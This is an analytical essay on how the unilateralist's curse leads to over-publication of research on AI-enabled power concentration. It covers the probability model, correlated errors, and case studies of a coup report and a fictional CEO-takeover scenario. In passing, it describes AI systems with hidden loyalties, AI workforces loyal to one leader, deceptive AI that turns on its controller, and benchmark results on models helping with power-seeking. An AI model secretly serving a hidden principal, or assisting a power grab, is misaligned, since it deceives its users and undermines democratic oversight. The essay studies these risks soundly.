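# The unilateralist's curse in publishing analyses of AI-enabled power concentration

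## The publication problem in research on AI and the concentration of power

The unilateralist's curse is the tendency for harmful initiatives to go ahead too often when any one of several well-meaning agents can undertake them on their own judgment. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) named the problem and illustrated it with cases from virology, geoengineering and nuclear physics. The curse can also apply to publishing research. If several people have the same risky finding and each is free to release it, the finding comes out as soon as one of them decides it should.

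The problem also arises in a young branch of AI research that studies how a small group could use AI to seize or keep extreme power. A detailed account of that danger may warn the public, but it may also help someone plan to seize power.

### What the analysts study

Power is very unequal today, but no single group holds most of it. *Extreme power concentration*, an overview by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, notes that more than two billion people live in electoral democracies and that no company earns as much as 1% of world output. The worry is that advanced AI could change this and leave a handful of people making all the important decisions about the future. Longview Philanthropy's 2026 *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration* describes the same outcome as a small group gaining "durable control over the lives of everyone else".

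Stead and Hobbs give a more exact definition, with three conditions, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*. AI must enable one actor or a small group to acquire power, they must use that power to disempower a majority of people, and the disempowerment must become entrenched, so that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. A company that grew enormously rich from AI, but that voters, courts and rivals could still restrain, would meet only the first condition. A coup in one country might not qualify either. As 80,000 Hours observes, no single government makes all the important decisions today, so capturing one would be at most a large step towards extreme power concentration. These definitions concern power held by humans. AI systems taking power for themselves is a related subject, and 80,000 Hours concedes that the two can't be cleanly separated.

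The main reason to think AI could concentrate power is that it may end a very old dependence on other people. Anyone who wants to rule a country or run a giant company needs soldiers, officials, judges or employees, and those people can refuse, resign or blow the whistle. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million. In a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought described labour as something that everyone can sell and nobody can confiscate. If AI systems can do all economically valuable work, most people lose that leverage, and small groups can carry out projects that most of humanity would find abhorrent.

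Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, sorted the danger into three risk factors, and Longview's list of mechanisms a year later is close to theirs:

- AI workforces loyal to one leader. An institution replaces its staff with AI systems that serve the person at the top ahead of the law or the constitution.
- Hidden loyalties. An AI system appears to work for its users while it advances the interests of someone else.
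- Exclusive access. A few people keep the most capable systems for themselves.

Other analysts put more weight on slower processes. Hadshar expects that great wealth and a public less able to understand what is going on will matter alongside any outright seizure of power, and worries most about the combination.

A "power-concentration analysis" is any published study of how AI could let a small group gain or keep extreme power, and of how to prevent it. Stead and Hobbs mostly sort concepts, whereas *Paths to extreme power concentration*, by the pseudonymous nonplus (2026), gives a probability for each of the main routes and estimates a roughly 23% chance that a group of fewer than 25 people will gain control of humanity's future. That estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what their controllers intend, and it rests largely on the author's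 gut estimates. The analysis appeared openly on November 26, 2026, so such work is still being published.

### A small field with new money

In September 2025, 80,000 Hours knew of only a few dozen people doing this work, at a handful of organisations, and of fewer who did it full time. In 2026 the full-time number may have been no more than about a dozen. These are impressions from people close to the field, and nobody has run a census, but they agree on the order of magnitude. 80,000 Hours lists Forethought, Apollo Research, Redwood Research, the Institute for Law & AI and the Future of Life Institute among the organisations that are active or interested. The same names recur across publications. Hadshar, for example, wrote the 80,000 Hours overview, co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups* and commented on a draft of Stead and Hobbs's definition.

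Funders have begun to support work on AI-enabled power concentration. In September 2025, 80,000 Hours knew of only one public grant round, a $4 million programme. This was evidently the Future of Life Institute's *How to mitigate AI-driven power concentration*, which took applications in 2024 and funded 13 projects. The institute had expected to award between $1 million and $4 million in total. Its *OpenMined Foundation* (2025) records a recommended grant of $1,661,750, more than two-fifths of the maximum, for a system that would pay publishers and other data providers when AI companies query their content. Other grants went to investigative journalism at the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and at CalMatters and The Markup.

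That kind of work gives someone trying to seize power little to copy. At least two of the 13 projects come closer to raising the publication problem. Formation Research set out to build specific threat models, which describe who could do the harm and how, for scenarios in which a power structure becomes permanent. Another team aimed to map the most likely scenarios for AI-enabled power concentration and the weak points in current systems of government.

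Longview's call was more ambitious. It offered grants that would typically run from $100,000 to $2 million a year across twelve priority areas, plus separate funding for individuals who want to move into the field, and it closed on July 2, 2026. Longview describes the area as "nascent" and asks for threat modelling, among other things. It also expects applicants to consider how others could misuse their results. But companies that take its money must release what they produce to the public for free, unless there are legitimate security concerns.

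More funding means more authors, and some of them will come from outside the circle that 80,000 Hours described. One example is *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau et al., 2026), written mostly by researchers at universities in Argentina. *PowerBench* calls existing research on people who use AI to seek power "largely theoretical" and adds a measurement, testing 24 language models with requests for help gaining power or taking it from others. The models refused 13.8% of the requests to take power from an individual and 41.3% of those to take it from a whole society.

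### How a warning can do harm

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) provides a term for the risk of publishing. An information hazard is a risk of harm from spreading true information, either because the information causes harm directly or because it enables someone to cause harm.

Bostrom distinguished several forms that dangerous information can take. It can be specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, or a general idea, which may be all that a capable reader needs to work out the rest. Merely drawing attention to information can also be hazardous, even when all of it is already public. An adversary has to search among countless ways of doing harm, so an author who singles out the most potent has done part of the search. Bostrom concluded that the more closely defenders focus on their greatest vulnerabilities, the more useful their findings become to an attacker.

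The hazard of power-concentration analyses lies mainly in the ideas they contain and the attention they attract. They contain little that resembles a pathogen's sequence, and their hazard is hard to judge because there is often no single dangerous line that an editor could remove. Even measurements that developers need to correct bias can be misused, since anyone can read them. PowerBench tests whether models treat users differently according to nationality and language, and Martorell and colleagues acknowledge that users could exploit such differences once they learned of them. The differences by nationality were small, at most 1.7 percentage points in raw refusal rates between the American and the Chinese side, but the differences by language were large within individual models.

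80,000 Hours names three ways that work against power concentration could backfire by making the danger more prominent. It could provoke those who stand to gain from concentrated power to oppose safeguards. It could give power-seekers ideas, because researchers work out and publicize how a few people might come to dominate everyone else. And it could start a scramble in which people try to seize power first because they believe everyone else is trying to consolidate it.

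80,000 Hours reached all three possibilities by reasoning, without a documented case of any of them, and each involves different readers. Only someone who already wants power, or is open to seeking it, can take ideas from an analysis, and how much they can take depends on how much it explains. An analysis can provoke opposition or a scramble without such detail. A rival who reads only that a seizure of power is feasible, and that others may be planning one, has a motive to move early. An author who keeps to generalities therefore reduces the danger of giving power-seekers ideas but may do little to reduce the other two.

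However, publishing can also help prevent power concentration, because institutions cannot guard against a danger that nobody has described. An auditor will not test an AI system for hidden loyalties without knowing that such loyalties are possible. Legislators will not ask who commands a ministry's AI workforce if it has never occurred to them that one person could. The argument for publishing is stronger because nearly everyone has an interest in prevention. 80,000 Hours says that most of today's powerful people could lose out if one small group took power, and expects them to resist if they can tell what is happening. Longview likewise wants the public "to be well informed to stand as a check against powerful entities". Stead and Hobbs hope that their framework will make the risk more salient to researchers and decision-makers, though 80,000 Hours fears that it could also become more salient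 to the wrong people.

Silence also has dangers. Bostrom warned that clumsy attempts to suppress a discussion often backfire, because an adversary who notices the concealment may infer that the hidden idea is valuable. *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book by Peter Wright, became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it.

Deciding whether to publish an analysis requires judgment. The author has to guess who will read it, what those readers already know, and whether it will be more useful to defenders or usurpers. Sensible people will answer these questions differently, and the unilateralist's curse arises from that disagreement.

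### Ten researchers and one decision

Bostrom and colleagues call this a unilateralist situation, in which each member of a group can undertake or block an initiative regardless of what the others think. One of their historical cases is close to the present subject. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb, and each had chosen to keep it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, believed that this secrecy left nuclear policy to a security elite without proper public scrutiny. They pieced the mechanism together and published it, accepting that the article might help other countries build the weapon. One magazine's decision was enough to end the secrecy that four governments had kept. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether publishing was a mistake.

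Things can go wrong in such a situation even if nobody is selfish or reckless. Each person's estimate of the value of going ahead contains some error, and some estimates are too high while others are too low. If the group acted on its average estimate, many of these errors would cancel. But the most favourable estimate determines whether anyone acts, and that estimate is likely to be too high. The more people who could act, the larger that error tends to be.

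Suppose ten researchers have each worked out much the same account of how a small group could use AI to entrench itself. All ten want to prevent that. Nine conclude that the account would help a usurper more than it would help the public, and withhold it. The tenth weighs the same considerations, decides that the warning is worth the risk, and posts the account online. Anyone can now read it, so the nine decisions to withhold it have had no effect.

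## How independent decisions lead to too much publication

In a model that Bostrom and colleagues published in 2016, when ten careful researchers each assess an analysis that is moderately harmful and hard to judge, the most likely outcome is that exactly one of them misjudges it. The chance that at least one does is 82%.

### The model

The value of publication, V, is the net effect on the common good of releasing an analysis. N is the number of people or groups who could each release the same material. V is the same whoever publishes, and nobody knows what V is. Each potential publisher forms an estimate, which equals V plus an individual error, and publishes if the estimate is above zero, meaning that release seems to do more good than harm.

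The errors all follow one distribution, F, where F(x) is the probability that an error is no larger than x. They are also independent, so one researcher's mistake carries no information about another's. Suppose now that the analysis is in fact harmful, so that V is negative. The chance of release follows in four steps:

1. A researcher's estimate is above zero only if her error is greater than −V. She has to overrate the analysis by more than the harm it would do.
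2. Her error stays at or below that level with probability F(−V). She therefore withholds with probability F(−V) and wrongly publishes with probability 1 − F(−V).
3. Independent probabilities multiply, so all N researchers withhold with probability F(−V)^N.
4. In every other case at least one of them publishes. The probability of that is 1 − F(−V)^N.

Each additional researcher multiplies the chance that everyone stays silent by another factor below 1. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, proves that the chance of wrongful release therefore approaches certainty as the number of researchers grows. The one exception is when errors have an upper limit and the harm exceeds it, because then nobody can make a large enough mistake.

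To put numbers on this, Bostrom and colleagues assumed that researchers' errors follow the standard normal distribution, a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. V is therefore measured in standard deviations of a researcher's error. About two-thirds of errors are smaller than one standard deviation, so an analysis with V = −1 does harm about as large as a typical error in judging it, and one with V = −2 does twice as much harm. V does not measure harm in lives or money, so an analysis could do enormous damage and still have a V close to zero if its effects were hard enough to foresee.

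At V = −1, F(1) is 0.841, so one researcher working alone withholds the analysis 84% of the time and publishes it 16%. With four researchers, the chance that all withhold is 0.841 to the fourth power, or 0.501, which leaves a 49.9% chance of release. (Bostrom and colleagues say the chance passes 50% at four people, but it is still just under 50% there.) The same calculation gives the other entries below.

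| Researchers able to publish (N) | Chance of release at V = −1 | Chance of release at V = −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2% |
| 4 | 50% | 9% |
| 5 | 58% | 11% |
| 12 | 87% | 24% |
| 30 | 99% | 50% |

About twelve people may have worked full time on AI-enabled power concentration in 2026, though they may not all have been able to release the same analysis.

The two columns also show how much more accurate judgment reduces the risk. Suppose new evidence halved everyone's typical error. The harm would be the same, but V, which is measured in units of that error, would move from −1 to −2, and the chance of release among twelve researchers would drop from 87% to 24%. Growth in the field can cancel this gain, since thirty researchers at V = −2 run the same risk as four at V = −1.

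The 2013 version also gives the expected effect of leaving everyone to decide alone, which is V multiplied by the chance of release. For twelve researchers, the expected damage peaks at 0.92 units when V is about −1.2. It falls to 0.48 at V = −2 and to 0.05 at V = −3, where hardly anyone makes a big enough mistake to release the analysis. On this model, most of the damage comes from analyses in the middle of the range, which are harmful enough to matter and ambiguous enough for somebody to misjudge.

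Good analyses fare very differently. If V = +1, a single researcher wrongly withholds the analysis 16% of the time, but it stays unpublished only if everyone makes that mistake. With four researchers the chance is below 0.1%. One error is enough to release a harmful analysis, while N errors are necessary to suppress a useful one. (Where any one member can block release, the imbalance runs the other way.)

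### Why good motives and unbiased judgment do not help

Every researcher in the model wants to publish only what serves the common good. An author who cares about citations or grants may have other reasons to publish harmful work, but Bostrom and colleagues treat self-interest as a separate source of bad decisions. Removing self-interest from a real field would bring it closer to the case in the table above, where twelve altruists still release a harmful analysis 87% of the time.

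The researchers are also unbiased, so each researcher's overestimates and underestimates would balance out over many analyses. The group still leans towards publication, because a researcher who underrates an analysis and stays silent does not stop anyone else from publishing it.

The model also shows how far the most favourable estimate is likely to overshoot. The largest of twelve independent standard normal errors averages about 1.6, and the largest of thirty averages about 2.0. So when V = −1, the most optimistic of twelve people will on average rate the analysis at about +0.6, which favours publishing. She need not have been careless. She may have read the same material as her colleagues and thought about it for just as long, and she may be unable to tell from her own reasoning that her estimate is the highest.

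General pessimism would reduce the problem without ending it. If every researcher underrated every analysis by one standard deviation, the chance of releasing an analysis with V = −1 would match the V = −2 column, at 24% for twelve people and 50% for thirty. Bostrom and colleagues note that the chance of a mistaken release still grows with N under such a bias. General optimism would add to the danger, but it is separate from the curse because it would mislead even a researcher who was the only person able to publish.

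It would help if researchers recognized that others face the same choice and set a threshold above zero for the estimated value of publishing, but nobody in the basic model does this.

### The same mistake in auctions

An older version of this problem is the winner's curse, which Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at Atlantic Richfield, described in 1971. When several companies bid for the right to drill on the same piece of seabed, the oil is worth about the same to all of them, but nobody knows how much there is, so each company relies on its own experts. *The Winner's Curse* (Thaler, 1988) explains that even if the experts are right on average, the company with the highest estimate tends to bid the most, so the winner is likely to have overestimated the site's value. It then loses money or earns less than it expected.

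Thaler and Imas (2025), in *Economics anomalies are interesting to read about, but do they matter?*, put the engineers' insight in terms of sampling, noting that a company's winning bids are not a random sample of all its bids. Similarly, if anyone can publish alone, then of all the analyses people consider publishing, those that somebody overrates are more likely to become public.

An experiment by Bazerman and Samuelson, which Thaler recounts, illustrates the effect. In 48 auctions, business students in Boston bid for jars of coins and other small objects. Each jar was worth $8, though the students did not know it. Their estimates averaged only $5.13, but the winning bids averaged $10.01, so the average winner lost about $2.

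In experiments by Kagel and Levin, groups of three to five bidders usually made money, but groups of six or seven lost an average of $0.88 per auction, where the theory of rational bidding predicted a profit of $4.68. Participants bid more aggressively as the number of rivals grew, whereas a rational bidder would become more cautious, because winning against many others is stronger evidence of having overestimated the item's value.

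In a laboratory auction, managers from construction firms, who bid for contracts all the time, did no better than students. The experimenters thought the managers had learned rules of thumb that worked in their own trade but didn't carry over to an unfamiliar setting. This result is a reason to doubt that experts on AI and political power will correct for the unilateralist's curse by instinct.

The evidence for the winner's curse is more mixed in real auctions than in the laboratory. One study of 1,223 oil and gas leases issued in the Gulf of Mexico between 1954 and 1969 found an average loss of $192,128 per lease in present value, and only 22% of the leases were profitable. A second study of the same sales used different assumptions about interest rates and oil prices and concluded that the companies had made money overall. Even so, it estimated that 12 of 18 bidders would have earned more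 by bidding less.

Unlike a bidder, who seeks private gain and pays for her own mistake, the researcher in the model is trying to benefit everyone, and everyone is harmed if she is wrong. She also gets less feedback that might teach her to be more careful. An oil company finds out whether it overbid when it drills, but a researcher who publishes an account of how a small group could entrench itself may never learn whether such a group read it.

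The winner's curse also depends on the prize having the same value for all bidders. *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2020* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2020) contrasts this with a charity auction for dinner with a celebrity, where each bidder's valuation doesn't depend on anyone else's. The unilateralist's curse likewise requires a V that is the same for all researchers and that they can get right or wrong. Two people who agree on every consequence of publishing, and differ only in which ones they want, are not making errors that a better estimate could fix.

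### The average and the highest estimate

Much of the mathematical support for the wisdom of crowds goes back to a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives a modern statement. A group chooses by majority vote between two options, one of which is correct. If each member has the same probability of being right, above one half, and the members are right or wrong independently of one another, then the probability that the majority is right rises as the group grows (through odd numbers, to avoid ties) and approaches 1.

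Bostrom and colleagues call the curse "the obverse" of this theorem. Condorcet's original result concerns votes, and they restate it in terms of the group's average estimate, but the contrast with the highest estimate holds in either form. As a group grows, its majority becomes more reliable, but it also becomes more likely that somebody in the group is badly mistaken. When V = −1, as before, each researcher is right 84% of the time. In a group of five, the majority is wrong 3% of the time, but at least one member is wrong 58% of the time. In a group of eleven, the figures are 0.4% and 85%.

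Averaging the researchers' estimates works much like a majority vote. With twelve independent researchers, the average of their errors has a standard deviation of 0.29, and the chance that their average estimate favours releasing an analysis with V = −1 is below one in 3,000. If each can act alone, the same twelve people with the same opinions release it 87% of the time. Together they have enough information to decide correctly almost every time, but that information is lost when one opinion out of twelve is enough to release the analysis. A vote would recover most of it.

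### When researchers make the same mistakes

All these figures assume that researchers' errors are independent, which is unlikely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that common causes can link people's judgments even if they have never met or discussed the question. They may have seen the same evidence, or learned the same concepts and methods. When that shared background misleads one of them, it probably misleads the others too. Researchers on power concentration share much of their background, because their field is small and has little literature.

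A simple way to include this is to split each researcher's error into a part that everyone shares and a part that is hers alone:

error = √ρ · U + √(1 − ρ) · W

U is the shared part of the error and has one value for the whole group. W is the private part and differs from person to person. U and W are independent standard normal variables. Each researcher's total error then still has a standard deviation of 1, so nobody's judgment has become better or worse, and any two researchers' errors have a correlation of ρ.

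Statisticians use the same technique when they compare several treatments with one control group. An unlucky draw in the control group distorts every comparison. *Dunnett's and Tukey's procedures under mixed model covariance structures* (Ivanchenko and Yamnenko, 2026) sets out the standard case, in which groups of equal size produce a correlation of exactly one half between comparisons. The publication problem has the same mathematical form, with researchers in place of treatments.

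To find the chance of release, first hold the shared part fixed at some value u. Only the private errors now vary, and because they are independent, their probabilities multiply as before. Each researcher withholds with probability Φ((−V − √ρ·u) / √(1 − ρ)), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Raising this to the power N gives the chance that all withhold for that value of u. The last step is to average over every possible u, giving each its weight under the bell curve, φ(u):

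chance that nobody publishes = ∫ Φ((−V − √ρ·u) / √(1 − ρ))^N φ(u) du

With V = −1 and ρ = 0.5, the expression inside Φ simplifies to √2 − u. For N = 12, numerical integration gives 0.43, so the chance of release is about 57%, down from 87% with independent errors. For four researchers it falls from 50% to 37%, and for thirty from 99% to 71%. For one researcher it stays at 16%, since there are no other errors to correlate with hers. The correlation of 0.5 is illustrative, not measured from the field.

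The curse weakens because twelve people who think alike are less likely to include someone far too optimistic than twelve who don't. But the outcome now depends heavily on the shared part of their errors, U. The twelve release the harmful analysis 99% of the time if U is one standard deviation too high, and only 9% of the time if it is one standard deviation too low.

Shared errors also make the group's combined judgement much less reliable. At a correlation of 0.5, the average of the twelve estimates favours releasing the harmful analysis about 9% of the time, compared with less than once in 3,000 cases when errors are independent. All twelve favour release in about one in 280 cases, compared with about one in four billion when errors are independent.

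Adding more people of the same kind barely improves the group's average judgment, because they share the same error. In about 8% of cases, that error alone outweighs the harm, so the typical researcher judges wrongly. A larger group makes a wrong majority more likely in those cases, so adding such people can't reduce the error rate below about 8%.

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that dependent sources provide only as much information as a smaller number of independent ones. For N opinions in which every pair has the same correlation ρ, that number is N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ). Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to panels of AI models. Twelve opinions with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 1.85 independent ones, and adding more opinions with the same correlation never raises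 that number above two.

Correlation reduces the unilateralist's curse much less than it reduces the value of the group's collective judgment. The twelve researchers' 57% chance of a mistaken release is about what five independent researchers would produce, even though pooling their advice is only as informative as consulting fewer than two independent people.

Agreement among colleagues is less reassuring when they may share the same mistaken belief. For instance, eleven colleagues might all tell an author that a draft is harmless because they all wrongly assume that nobody who wants to seize power would learn anything new from it.

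Researchers have measured this kind of correlation in AI models, which are easy to test in bulk. Kohli asked nine models from seven developers to label the relationship between pairs of sentences and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The nine models' votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a lower average correlation, 0.206, among ten models that judged pairs of answers, but those ten were still equivalent to only 3.51 independent judges.

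Forecasting, which is closer to predicting what a publication will do, produced the highest figures. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three models on 568 questions correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, although the shared training data may have contained some of the answers.

These results concern particular models on particular tasks, and they don't measure how human researchers decide whether to publish. They do matter if researchers ask AI for advice on that decision. If twelve authors each consulted the same model, its errors would enter all twelve estimates, and their judgments would become more alike even if they never spoke to each other.

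## How well the model fits this field

In the model, several people hold the same analysis, and each decides once whether to release it. Two publications from 2025 show that authors in this field depart from the model in several ways, some of which worsen the curse and some of which lessen it.

### Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups

Davidson and colleagues released their report on AI-enabled coups through Forethought in April 2025. It is 48 pages long, excluding the summary and references. Fifteen of those pages cover mitigations and another six are an appendix of proposed rules for using AI, so a little over two-fifths of the report is about prevention. Ten pages describe concrete paths to a coup, and another ten explain the three risk factors behind them.

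The authors describe even the concrete paths to a coup in fairly general terms. They sort possible coups into broad kinds, explain why AI might make each kind feasible, and add fictional scenarios, most of them a single paragraph. A reader learns what could happen and why, but gets little help with carrying out a coup.

How much harm an idea can do depends on who reads it. Davidson and colleagues think that many people who might seize power are opportunists, who would act only if they came across an easy chance. This gives them hope, because safeguards that remove easy chances might prevent most attempts. But if they are right, publication is also riskier, because an opportunist may not notice a chance until somebody describes it, whereas a determined plotter will look for one anyway.

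The report's acknowledgments thank 38 people by name, "and many other reviewers", for comments and criticisms on drafts. They include Erica De Bruin, Taeko Hiroi and Robert Kaufman, political scientists whose work on coups and democratic decline appears in the references, so some of the feedback came from outside AI research. This is far more scrutiny than the lone researcher in the model gets. However, a reviewer can correct an argument about military command without considering who else will read it, and nothing in the acknowledgments indicates that anyone asked the reviewers whether to publish the report.

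In the body of the report, Davidson and colleagues don't discuss whether publishing it could help a usurper, but they do recognize the general problem. They want AI companies to assess the risk that someone could use their systems for a coup, and to publish "redacted versions" of the results. Where full disclosure would enable misuse, they want companies to share the information with a wider circle of trusted people, including employees, officials and legislators from all major parties, and they want independent auditors to check the redactions. They don't say whether they applied a similar test to their own work.

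Davidson did not raise the question in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* either, a two-hour interview about the report on the AXRP podcast. His advice on presentation was about tone. He thought that talk of coups can sound extreme and accusatory, and that a phrase such as "system integrity" often works better. He also called for more detailed threat modelling, partly because working through each step can suggest new safeguards. Davidson and his co-authors clearly wanted an audience. 80,000 Hours released an interview with him on the day the report came out, and Forethought's own podcast ran an episode on countermeasures, *How can we prevent AI-enabled coups*.

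The authors may still have discussed the risk privately, and later the same year Hadshar warned in a written overview for the 80,000 Hours website that such research could give power-seekers ideas. But an outsider cannot tell what value the authors assigned to V, or whether any reviewer assigned a lower one.

### A more concrete scenario

*How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (Kastner, 2025) went into more detail six months later. It follows the head of one fictional company through a series of dated episodes, with technical footnotes that discuss alternatives. The whole piece is a single story, whereas the Forethought report spends only a paragraph on a story. It is still fiction about AI systems far beyond those of 2025, and Kastner concedes in a footnote that some of the technical material may be obsolete by the time such systems exist.

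The AI Futures Project published the scenario with several cautions. It says that any resemblance to real people is coincidental and that policymakers should not fix on this one path, and it sets out safeguards in a closing note. In another note, it points out that an executive could not easily tell a loyal AI from one that was using him and would later turn on him. The team hopes this may deter anyone tempted to seize power this way, so it had at least considered that a potential usurper might read the scenario. But the notes include no assessment of the risk of publishing it.

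In comments on the forum LessWrong about *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, Kastner mentioned leaving one possibility out of the post but didn't say why. Kastner had also replaced an earlier ending because a different one seemed more plausible. Readers there mostly argued about whether the story could happen. On the AI Futures Project's own site, one reader thanked Kastner for offering something to discuss and listed six more scenarios to explore.

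The two decisions to publish were not independent. Kastner drew heavily on the Forethought report and thanked Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, who wrote it, for feedback. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project had in turn reviewed the Forethought draft. If any of the three Forethought writers had thought Kastner's extra detail dangerous, they could have objected before it came out. That is more contact than the model allows, but people who review each other's work are more likely to share blind spots.

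### Authors decide how much to say

Instead of publishing or withholding a whole draft, an author who worries about it can cut a passage, replace an example with a general description, or show the full version only to a few people. This weakens the curse, because someone who feels bound to warn the public can do so without publishing the riskiest parts.

Even if every author publishes something, the curse can persist as an excess of detail, because the most optimistic author can still set the level of detail for everyone. Suppose that there is an ideal level, and that each author aims for it but misses by an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1. If twelve authors publish, readers can turn to the most detailed version, which on average overshoots the ideal by 1.63 units. If the damage grows with the square of the distance from the ideal, the expected damage is about three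 times what a single author would cause (1.63² plus a variance of 0.32, against 1). The most detailed of the twelve versions says too little only once in 4,096 cases, compared with half the time for a single author.

Some details become public without anyone really deciding to publish them. During the AXRP interview, Davidson and the host, Daniel Filan, came up with points that Davidson said he had not thought of before, including a way to check that chips are running the AI model they are supposed to. That idea would help defenders, but a harmful one could be revealed in the same way before anyone had estimated its V.

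Joint authorship makes mistaken publication less likely. The Forethought report has three coauthors, and by convention coauthors publish only if all agree. At V = −1, one researcher wrongly favours release 16% of the time. Three researchers all do so only 0.4% of the time if their errors are independent, and about 3% of the time if their errors have a correlation of 0.5. The real benefit is probably smaller, because people who expect a project to do harm seldom join it, and a coauthor who withdraws may not be able to stop the others.

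### What other people publish

The model gives each analysis its own V, regardless of what else is published, but papers that would each do good alone can do harm together. One paper might explain why a certain safeguard matters, and another, written for a different purpose, might show how such safeguards fail. Authors who judged their own papers perfectly, one at a time, would still publish both. This problem is separate from the curse but makes it worse, because an author who has to guess what others will publish will make larger errors about V.

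Authors in this field combine earlier work. Davidson and colleagues brought together political scientists' research on coups and computer scientists' research on hidden behaviour in AI systems, and Kastner built on their report. A would-be usurper could plausibly find the combination more useful than the parts, but neither publication contains evidence that anyone has.

More reassuringly, later authors may add little once an idea is public. The broad idea of a dictatorship built on AI is older than either publication. The AI Futures Project quotes an email, released in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Sam Altman, in which Ilya Sutskever wrote that one goal of OpenAI was to "avoid an AGI dictatorship". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can do.) Some of the people best placed to seize power with AI had therefore considered the possibility long before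 Forethought wrote about it. Knowledge of how ordinary coups work is even older. When Filan asked about this, Davidson drew much of his answer from Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power*, a scholarly book published in 2014.

The most dangerous readers may eventually have no need for published analyses. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that the head of an AI company might divert 1% of its computing power and get the equivalent of a million talented people looking for ways to seize power. A report by three researchers would add little to that effort. People trying to prevent a coup, who would lack such AI, might benefit more from it. This weakens the case for withholding a report, but only when the concern is readers who already have both the AI and the intention to seize power. The argument does not apply to a report that gives someone the idea of seizing power or helps them get into a position to do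 it.

Expecting others to publish can also make authors less careful. Suppose V = −1 and a researcher has eleven colleagues with the same analysis, each deciding independently. The chance that at least one of them releases it is 85%, so her release makes a difference only 15% of the time, and its expected effect is −0.15 instead of −1. The effect is still negative, so "someone will publish it anyway" is not a sufficient reason to publish. But a modest side benefit, such as credit for being first, could outweigh the harm she expects to add. If all twelve reason this way, the analysis will be released because each of them expected someone else to release it.

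### Decisions that can be repeated but not reversed

The model assumes each person decides once, but real researchers can reconsider, and newcomers join them. This strengthens the curse because publication cannot be undone, so a harmful analysis stays unpublished only if everyone keeps deciding to withhold it. If twelve researchers made a fresh, independent judgment in each of three years, the chance of release at V = −1 would rise from 87% to 99.8%. Few people judge the same question afresh each year, so the true increase would be smaller, but extra opportunities to publish never lower the chance of release.

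Time can also change V. Technical details may go out of date, as Kastner expects some of those in the scenario to do, and an analysis that would be risky today could become harmless once institutions fix the weakness it describes. But Davidson and colleagues argue that safeguards must be in place by the time AI systems can meaningfully assist with a coup. A warning published after that would have lost much of its value.

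### Disagreements that better evidence would not settle

In the model, people disagree because they make errors about a single true V. Some disagreements in this field are about facts. Members of the AI Futures Project team gave guesses from 2% to 20% for the probability that a chief executive will use AI to become dictator, assuming that AI systems do not take over themselves. Colleagues who differ tenfold on this probability can hardly be precise about how much one publication would change it. Individual errors about V are therefore probably large compared with V itself, which makes mistaken release more likely.

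Other disagreements are about values. In the AXRP interview, Davidson described two ways to judge an AI-enabled coup in a less powerful country. Someone who cares mainly about the very long-term future might consider it a lesser loss, because that country is unlikely to control much of that future. Someone with a humanitarian outlook would see a disaster for the people who live there. Two authors who differ in this way could disagree about publishing an analysis that might help such a country's ruler without either having made an error.

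When authors disagree about publishing because their values differ, the one with the most permissive values still decides for everyone. But her colleagues cannot show that she made a mistake, and averaging their opinions would produce a compromise instead of a better estimate. The curse is therefore a weaker explanation of error in such cases. Her colleagues may still object that one person's values should not settle a matter that affects them all.

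### Who counts as a potential publisher

The model also requires a value for N, which is unknown. The size of the field is a poor guide, because N counts only people who could release the same material. For the Forethought report, N could be one if the three authors decided as a team. It could be at least 41 if it includes the named reviewers, although a reviewer who posted a colleague's draft would break a strong convention. It could also include an unknown number of people who might have worked out similar ideas on their own. If V = −1 and errors are independent, the chance of release is 16% with one potential publisher and 99.9% with 41. Nobody can therefore use the model to calculate the odds for a real draft, although uncertainty about N doesn't make the curse itself stronger or weaker.

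### Why nobody can count the cases

Documenting an instance of the curse requires evidence that at least two people or groups had much the same analysis, and that one withheld it because of the harm it might do while another released it. The hydrogen bomb article comes close, since several governments were known to have kept the secret that *The Progressive* published. For the two publications of 2025, the record shows who wrote them, who commented and how much detail the authors chose to include, but not that anyone else had the same material and withheld it. Someone may have done so, but neither publication is a documented case.

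Outsiders cannot see a withheld analysis. There is no paper to cite, and an author who announced that she was withholding a dangerous idea would draw attention to it. If someone else later publishes the same idea, readers cannot tell that anyone had withheld it.

A made-up example shows how little observers can learn from the published record. Suppose that 87 harmful analyses have come out, each with V = −1. If twelve people could have released each one, and their errors were independent, probably about 100 such analyses exist, 13 of them unpublished. If only one person could have released each, probably about 550 exist, more than 450 of them unpublished. An observer would see the same 87 papers in both cases, even though the curse is severe in the first and absent in the second.

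There are a few public signs of withholding. Kastner mentioned leaving something out but gave no reason, so the choice could reflect storytelling as easily as caution. Davidson told AXRP that he posts "basically all" of his research on LessWrong, which suggests that he withholds little finished work, though he may have dropped risky ideas before writing them up. Reviewers and funders see unpublished drafts and proposals, so a confidential survey of them could find some of the missing cases, but not analyses that were never shown to anyone.

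## What a researcher can do without consulting anyone

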